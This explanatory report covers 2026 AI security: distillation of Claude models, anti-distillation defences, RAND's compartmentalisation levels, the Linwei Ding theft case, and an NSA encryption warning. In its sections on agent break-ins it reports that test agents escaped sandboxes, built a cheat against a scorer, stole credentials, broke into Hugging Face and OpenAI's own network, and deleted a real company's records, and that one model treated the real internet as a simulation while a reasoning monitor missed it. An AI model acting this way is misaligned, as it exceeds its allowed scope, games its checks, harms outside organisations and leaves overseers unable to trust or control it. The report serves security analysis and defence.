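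Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the model sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt found a significant share of such answers. These answers suggest that the training data included text written by Claude, but they don't show which Claude model wrote it or how much it improved Kimi K3. Screenshots from Moonshot's service are weaker evidence, because some of its customers may really have been talking to Claude.

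The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, just over five weeks before K3's launch, and according to Freifeld it disabled access worldwide after the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on 12 June. Moonshot might have used Fable for some late fine-tuning, but most of K3's training had probably happened already. Anthropic's September report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, Zhipu's, though the government may have other evidence. Kratsios also said Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips, which would help explain K3's strength without any copying. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

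Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies considerable time and money, especially on coding and agent work, but there is not enough public evidence to say that it is the core of their progress. The controlled studies use student models far smaller than K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and nobody has published a comparison of a frontier-sized model trained with and without the copied answers.

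Copying a model also doesn't permanently limit a company to that model's level. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, where a smaller Claude Sonnet model, partly distilled from the larger Opus, was for a time the company's best. This is a counterexample to the later claim by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", as quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Lambert thinks a Chinese company is unlikely to overtake the models it copies this way, but it can add its own training to what it copies.

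### Defences and what they cost honest users

A developer can look for accounts that behave like a data-collection program. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits at once. A legitimate business that runs automated jobs overnight may look the same.

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people if copiers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 copiers' accounts and 9,990 honest users' accounts. Anthropic tries to reduce such errors by tracing groups of accounts to one organisation, and it can ask users it suspects to prove their identity. An identity check is better than an immediate ban, but honest users still have to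 hand over personal documents.

The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers slightly altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. This could spoil a training set, because the copier wouldn't know which answers to discard. It could also leave a wrongly suspected customer with worse code and no explanation. The agencies advise developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, since a secret switch would ruin their tests. They also suggest adding controlled noise to the answers, which can make a model less accurate.

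Hiding the reasoning protects the part of an answer that is most useful to copiers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, but *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned something from summaries. Both researchers and copiers have found flaws that expose hidden reasoning, including one at OpenAI that Townsend reported in October (*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, 2026). Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking the full steps behind an answer.

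Researchers have therefore tried to produce traces that people can use but students can't learn from. An early method, Antidistillation Sampling, changes the teacher's choice of words to make its traces less useful for training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that it often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and loops, which both customers and copiers could spot. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead has a model rewrite the traces, and reports cutting students' accuracy by 61.3% in the best case. A copier who knows about the defence could rewrite or filter the traces again. In October, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) was still addressing the trade-off between keeping traces useful to people and preventing students from learning from them.

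A defence at one company may only move the copying elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. SenseTime also used transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. It bought them from data vendors, who got them from services that relay requests to Claude. Account monitoring is much less useful against this kind of copying, because the requests came from people doing ordinary work.

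Developers can avoid most of this copying by keeping a model from the public, but that also denies it to honest users. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But Fable 5, the public version, shares Mythos 5's weights, so anyone who distils it is copying the restricted model, except for whatever the filters block. Anthropic also says its research found that general reasoning copied from a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills, even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. If that is right, filters on those subjects can slow the spread of a restricted capability but can't fully prevent it while the public version is available.

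## Theft of research methods and unpublished discoveries

A frontier developer's research can be worth stealing even for someone who has neither the developer's model weights nor an account to use its models. The research includes methods that make the next model better or cheaper, and it may include discoveries made with existing models, such as a new way to break a cipher.

### Why knowledge is harder to guard than weights

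A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but a training method is usually spread across code, design documents, slides, old chat threads and the memories of the people who worked on it.

In a 2026 RAND study of the problem, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A custom training pipeline may contain tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise. But the main idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough to explain over the phone.

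Some of the most useful knowledge doesn't look like a secret. The study's experts discussed the value of knowing what doesn't work. If a rival hears that a developer spent six months on a dead end, it can avoid repeating the work, and the employee who mentioned it over dinner may not realise that she gave anything away. Competitors also learn from products. Once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before answering, every competitor knows that the approach works, although not how to train a model to do it.

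### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

Twenty experts took part in the study, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half in writing. They judged which attackers could use each method of theft and which defences would stop it. Most worked in security and only one was included for expertise in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how spies operate than about how much researchers would lose by working in secret.

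The resulting list has 44 methods, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are:

- drawing information out of an employee who doesn't notice (intelligence officers call this elicitation)
- learning secrets from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a recording device inside it
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

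Someone photographing a screen through a window might capture the few lines that make a method work, but could not feasibly copy a trillion weights that way.

The experts rated the human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. This is consistent with RAND's 2024 scores, which gave amateurs little chance of succeeding with bribery or extortion. The routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out as open to everyone depend mostly on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. Amateurs can also ask friendly questions at a conference, though they can't plant an agent in a company.

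"Feasible" doesn't mean likely to succeed. Readers can't check the individual ratings, because the appendix the study cites for the full scores is about something else.

A company's own AI tools can also leak its methods. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal part of a secret method to an employee who is not allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects.

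### Compartments and what they cost

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only the parts of the research they need. The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights. Each level adds to the one below, and RAND assumes throughout that the developer already protects its weights. A developer could choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its methods.

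Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company that has a secret recipe for training models cheaply. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

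| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that watches important machines for intrusions | She reads the full recipe in a store open to all staff |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing by need to know; exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Code-named compartments; no personal devices; monitoring for odd behaviour | A cleared researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques, and the transfer sets off an alert |
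| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; planted false details that help trace leaks; travel rules | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No remote work; one compartment per person; possibly housing on site | A go-between passes on her request, and the summary arrives on a drive under the control of two people |

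A hacker who takes over Chen's account gets the recipe at ISL1, but from ISL2 upwards gets only what other teams have chosen to send her. Moving to ISL2 therefore improves security a lot for little effort. The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels. ISL3 would begin to slow people down, and the top two levels would change how the whole company works.

The summary answers only the question Chen asked. If the recipe contains a trick that would also solve a different problem in her work, she will never find out, because the recipe team doesn't know enough about that problem to tell her. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, which is why the study calls the one-compartment rule particularly hard for AI research. The study's experts mostly agreed that strong measures against states were necessary and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the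 protection was worth the expense, and the study doesn't estimate either one.

### What a stolen method is worth

The value of better methods lies in the computing they save. At the halving time of about eight months that the study cites, a developer that once needed an amount *C*₀ of computing for a given level of performance would, *t* months later, need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8).

After 12 months of improvement in methods, training a model to the same level of performance takes about 35% of the original amount of computing. A training run that cost $100 million would cost about $35 million a year later, even if chip prices had not fallen. A developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing as an up-to-date rival.

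The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that compared more than 200 results on two standard tests of how well models predict text. The true halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would mean a yearly gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

The figure also does not measure the value of any one secret. It covers the progress of the whole field, and researchers published many of the improvements, including the transformer. A thief gains only the developer's lead over published methods. If this lead were six months (an invented figure), someone who stole all of the developer's private methods would need 2^(−6/8), or about 59%, of the computing that public methods require. That would save about $200 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $500 million. Stealing only one of many methods would save less.

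That roughly matches the value Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the fictional recipe, which is hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. The thief could save again on every later run, but only until someone publishes the method or a better one replaces it. For a country that can't buy enough chips, a method that gets more out of each chip could be worth more than the dollar savings suggest.

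### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential files about the machines on which Google trains its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights, and only some of the material would count as algorithmic insights under RAND's definition, which excludes hardware but includes techniques for training across many chips.

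Ding joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading files to his personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year. Prosecutors alleged that he first pasted the material into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Counts of the files he took range from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial ran to over 2,000 pages.

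Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts that a young company in China, Rongshu, meanwhile offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Zhisuan wrote about Google's computing platform in one document: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

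A San Francisco jury took three hours to convict a former Google worker on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, Information Age reported.

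On 20 August, less than seven months after the conviction, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would help the Chinese government. He upheld the other seven counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over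 US AI trade-secret theft*.

Even that sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious theft. American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that prosecutors had trouble proving a large loss. Google still had its files, and reports of the trial describe Zhisuan's plans but no working copy of Google's platform.

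Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Both descriptions have some support, since Ding's business plans were shaky but he copied files for a year. It is worrying that someone so disorganised could keep copying files for so long at a company with Google's experience of espionage. RAND's study cites the case as an example of the risk from former employees, but Ding copied the files while he still worked at Google, so exit procedures would have come too late to stop most of the copying.

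### The NSA's encryption warning

A discovery can be even easier to use than a method, because its holder may not need to train anything. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover well-chosen primes from the product, or proved that no such way exists.

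If the two primes are too close together, their product can be factored with a shortcut that the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat described in the 17th century. The shortcut is to look for a square number slightly above the product that exceeds it by another square. For 8,051, the first candidate works, because 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7². So 8,051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. In 2022 the security researcher Hanno Böck used this shortcut to break encryption keys that some office printers had generated. People can use the shortcut without the talent that Fermat needed to find it. Likewise, someone with a code-breaking method that a frontier model had found might be able to run it on an ordinary computer, even after the developer had deleted the model.

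On 2 December 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA said these discoveries, alongside progress in quantum computing, posed a significant threat. It told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. But in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

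The officials didn't name the companies or describe the weaknesses. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack that a future quantum computer could use against post-quantum encryption, but an American official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, claims more than the officials did. But *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". His company sells internet security, but he had heard at least some of the details.

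World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, citing the Financial Times, reports that according to the NSA, adversaries could get the findings by stealing them or through their own research. The reasoning is sound, though the attribution to the NSA is second-hand.

Theft becomes easier as more people learn the secret. The companies' researchers knew first, then officials at several agencies, then at least one outside company. Any of them might keep notes that a spy could read. Restricting each person to part of the secret would limit this, but the people repairing the world's encryption need to know something about what is wrong with it. The NSA said what to replace without saying how to break it.

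Other researchers can rediscover a secret method even if it never leaks. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but it lost exclusive knowledge of the method in 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently invented essentially the same system. Their version became the widely used standard known as RSA.

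A code-breaking discovery made with AI might not stay exclusive even that long, because several companies have models that are strong at mathematics. More than one company had made disclosures by December, although the officials didn't say whether any two had found the same weakness. Other researchers can also infer from the warning that there is something to find. The NSA's guidance lists encryption methods that operators should remove, which could suggest where to look, although some may be on the list for older reasons.

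Upgrading encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can, a practice CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a test for this problem. If information must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, the last messages sent under the old system need protection until *x* + *y* years from now. If an adversary can break that system sooner, some secrets will be exposed too early. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs 5 to upgrade would need the weakness to stay unknown to adversaries for 25 years, about six times as long as Cocks's invention stayed exclusive.

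## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what they show about weight theft

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop so it can issue commands, read the results and choose its next step. Both companies had been testing how well their models could attack software. The published accounts don't list private model weights among what the agents took. However, OpenAI's agents also gained control of part of the research network at OpenAI, which has frontier weights that could be stolen.

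### How the agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure its models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has those filters, and an unreleased research model of similar size, which carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to cooperate with other agents.

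All the agents could fetch software from one shared store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

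Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that set. So the agents looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face inferred from its records that they wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it. Under either explanation, the agents were not looking for models to steal.

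From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the software store that was unknown to its maker. They found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed in public and used them to get started on the site. They also worked from a sandbox on the cloud platform Modal. A Modal customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 11 July the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one foothold there to administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

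### What they took from Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They collected keys to the company's cloud accounts, private network, code store and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private files belonging to CyberGym, an earlier test by the ExploitGym researchers.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline at length. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with the two tests, and the attack did not affect any other customer-facing models. The accounts from both companies therefore suggest that the agents did not take private weights from Hugging Face.

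That answer is fairly well supported. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs it recovered from the Modal sandbox. OpenAI worked from its own records and an outside account where the agents had stored stolen material. Both reconstructions are incomplete, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and Wijk and colleagues say a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data.

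The agents may have come close to some private models, though. On 12 July they forged a credential that worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service and began scanning datasets with it. Hugging Face uses that service for model files too, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the forged credential would have opened them. The agents had no use for model files, but a human thief with the same access might have looked for them.

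The largest private file the agents took, among those whose sizes OpenAI gives, was 731 megabytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would be nearly 1,400 times as large. But the smallest LLaMA model is about 4 gigabytes when quantised, or five to six times the size of that file. The agents' success is therefore decent evidence that a similar intruder could steal a small company's private model, but much weaker evidence that one could steal a frontier model. Even a thorough theft from Hugging Face would probably not have included closed frontier weights, since their developers keep them elsewhere.

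### The agents inside OpenAI's own network

The OpenAI part of the incident matters more for frontier weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of servers in the company's research environment. They read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A signing key had left the network during an earlier test run. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

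OpenAI's report mentions weights only when describing the clean-up. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the research model's family. It then moved the copies to restricted storage, removed them from the places where researchers had kept them, and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI may have worried that an intruder could reach the old locations, or it may mainly have wanted to stop its own staff from running a model that had just attacked another company. The report doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets would have unlocked stored weights. It also doesn't explicitly say that the agents never reached the weights, although such a detailed timeline would probably have mentioned it if OpenAI had found that they had.

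Outsiders have less evidence about the attack on OpenAI's own systems than about the Hugging Face case. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't include the OpenAI attack, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but OpenAI paid for that help.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An alarm on 27 June led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the software store. The responders rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face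 attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The monitoring worked better on 19 July. An alarm went off at 12:03, but the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders only began to stop the tests at 17:37. The five and a half hours between the alarm and the response would be long enough to send a trillion-weight model over a one-gigabit line. The agents are not known to have had such a line, and OpenAI may limit outgoing data from the systems that store weights. Still, a defence that relies on people noticing and stopping a transfer has to be faster than this.

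OpenAI had put these agents inside its research environment, an advantage that most outside attackers lack. In that respect, they were more like employees with logins than a criminal gang on the internet.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic describes what happened in each:

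- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and credentials from one of them opened a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its exercise, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
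- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's summary mentions user data, credentials and a database, but no model weights. The models also did not have to escape a sealed environment to reach the internet. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected, although Claude was told in its instructions that they were not. The incidents therefore show that a model can break into ordinary organisations from the internet, but not that it can escape a properly sealed environment, as OpenAI's agents did.

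Each run involved a single copy of Claude and lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so breaking into a real company doesn't require many cooperating agents. Anthropic worries most about Mythos 5, which kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. This behavior is a serious problem for anyone who wants models to behave well unsupervised, but it matters less for weight theft, because a human thief would tell the model to attack.

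Anthropic was also slow to discover the incidents. The first search missed the January case, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It admits that it had usually checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had ended. Anthropic presumably watches the servers that hold its weights more closely than it watched a partner's exercises, but nobody outside the company can measure by how much.

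### A simulated network without defenders

Real incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often an attack works. These break-ins became known because the agents made progress, and OpenAI mentions many other attempts that failed. A controlled test also counts the failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10 in May.

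The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes in twenty attempts by luck about 18% of the time. The fact that a model finished at all is more informative, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

Unlike a defended company's network, AISI's has no security team watching it and no defensive software, so a model loses nothing by setting off alarms that would end a real attack early. The result shows that a model can link many steps into a whole attack on a weakly defended network, but not whether it could do so without being detected. A thief who needs hours or months to move a frontier model's weights would have to avoid detection for that long.

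### From a break-in to a stolen model

To steal weights by hacking, an outsider has to break in, reach the weights, copy them out before anyone stops the transfer, and run the copy. The table shows how far through these steps each piece of evidence goes, with the two best-known weight leaks for comparison.

| Evidence | Break in | Reach the weights | Copy them out unnoticed | Run the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
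| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | No report of it, though they reached internal storage | Smaller private files left, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Not attempted |
| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI | Yes, with a start on the inside | No report of it | A signing key left; no report of large files | Not attempted |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes | No report of it | User data left in one case, which Anthropic discovered later | Not attempted |
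| AISI's simulated network | Yes, without defenders | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA and Miqu | Not needed | Not needed; the leakers had permission to hold a copy | Yes | Yes |

The evidence is strong for the first step but thin for the other three. Headlines about AI agents breaking into companies are therefore not reports of weight theft, or even of attempted weight theft. Conversely, as the last row shows, a developer could block every AI hacker and still lose a model to a trusted customer.

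How much better hacking adds to the risk depends on whether it helps with the later steps. The chance of a complete theft is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before:

*P*(theft) = *p*(break in) × *p*(reach) × *p*(copy) × *p*(run).

Suppose these are 50%, 30%, 20% and 90%, all invented figures. The product is 2.7%. If AI made the break-in certain and changed nothing else, the chance of theft would only double, to 5.4%. If AI doubled the chance at each of the first three steps, the chance of theft would rise eightfold, to about 22%. The July incidents suggest that skill at breaking in would carry over to some extent to reaching the weights, because the agents used each set of stolen credentials to reach the next system, and a thief inside a developer's network would look for a route to the weights in the same way. The incidents are weaker evidence about whether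 AI could help move terabytes out past people watching for such transfers.

A model could in principle copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. It would have to complete the same steps, and also pay for suitable hardware or take over someone else's. AISI, which tests the component skills separately, found that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Before the 2026 break-ins, it cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions. In the break-ins, models used some of those skills on real systems but still ran into ordinary obstacles. Mythos 5, for example, tried and failed to find money for a phone number. None of the companies' accounts describes a model trying to copy its own weights, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks.

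### Whether AI helps thieves more than defenders

RAND's scale of attackers depends heavily on expertise, which AI could make easy to obtain. A capable individual at OC2 might then be able to attempt what RAND expects of an OC3 crime syndicate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) similarly concludes from the attack that AI makes a broad and patient campaign easier to run. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents together achieved things that none could have alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI expects criminals to use such groups of agents soon.

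The July attack may not have been cheap, however. OpenAI hasn't published what the attack cost, but the company let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. As a rough comparison, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credits just to investigate. An OC2 attacker, with about $10,000, probably couldn't have paid for a campaign of that size in 2026, though the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly.

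Thieves also need a model that will carry out the attack. Anthropic says that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own filters and ExploitGym. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. A thief would need to get around a public model's safeguards or use an open-weight model.

Some routes to the weights involve little hacking. RAND estimates that top-priority state operations have at least a 60% chance of succeeding with 16 methods that are less promising for crime syndicates and insiders. Seven of the 16 rely on physical access or human sources, such as planted devices and planted employees. A model might help write a convincing message to an employee, but it can't carry a device into a building. An attacker with an excellent AI hacker would therefore move up RAND's scale in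 some categories but not in others.

Defenders have the same tools. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its own agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Commercial models' safeguards had hindered this work, and Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, warned in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* that companies will switch to models without such controls if they keep obstructing defenders.

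The flaws that OpenAI's agents used are also no longer secret. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, which makes the software store, and Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for a new version credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Every customer who installs the update gets the fixes. Project Glasswing applied the same idea on a larger scale.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies made these claims after studying the incidents, so the monitors may do worse against a new kind of attack. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case even in this retrospective test. It classified the harm as unreal because the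 model's reasoning referred to a simulation.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy of the break-ins were new, and recommends familiar measures such as giving each account as little access as possible and replacing credentials often. Anthropic had begun that kind of work in April 2026. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These measures make it harder for either a person or a program to reach the weights and copy them out.

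A frontier developer should have an advantage over most thieves because it can defend itself with its newest model before anyone else has one as good. But a better model doesn't help if people overrule its warnings or keep risky tests running. OpenAI's responders had enough information in early July to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

AI probably helps attackers who lack skill the most, since the best-resourced states already have plenty. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic if, as the Financial Times' sources claim, their defences are built to stop crime syndicates at best. If AI lets a syndicate find unknown flaws and move through a network as a state team would, defences that were enough to stop one in 2024 may no longer be, even if the developer has kept them all in place.

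## Open-weight models that catch up without theft

A developer can lose exclusive access to a capability without any theft if another company publishes an open-weight model that does the same things. Researchers estimate how long this takes by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

The usual method is to take an open model's score on a test and find out when a closed model first scored as well. The formula in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) is

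lag = *D* − *T*,

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or better. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several hard tests. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A short lag can therefore go with a large difference in ability.

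Epoch AI calculates the lag using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. A daily average includes the wait between releases, so if no open developer publishes a better model for a month, the lag grows by a month.

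The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations, even if it was probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag rose to six months.

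Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has a central score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so by the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. That test is more useful to someone who wants to know when an open model will match a closed one.

### Hacking tasks and newer figures

For restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview, open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more than their lag in general ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

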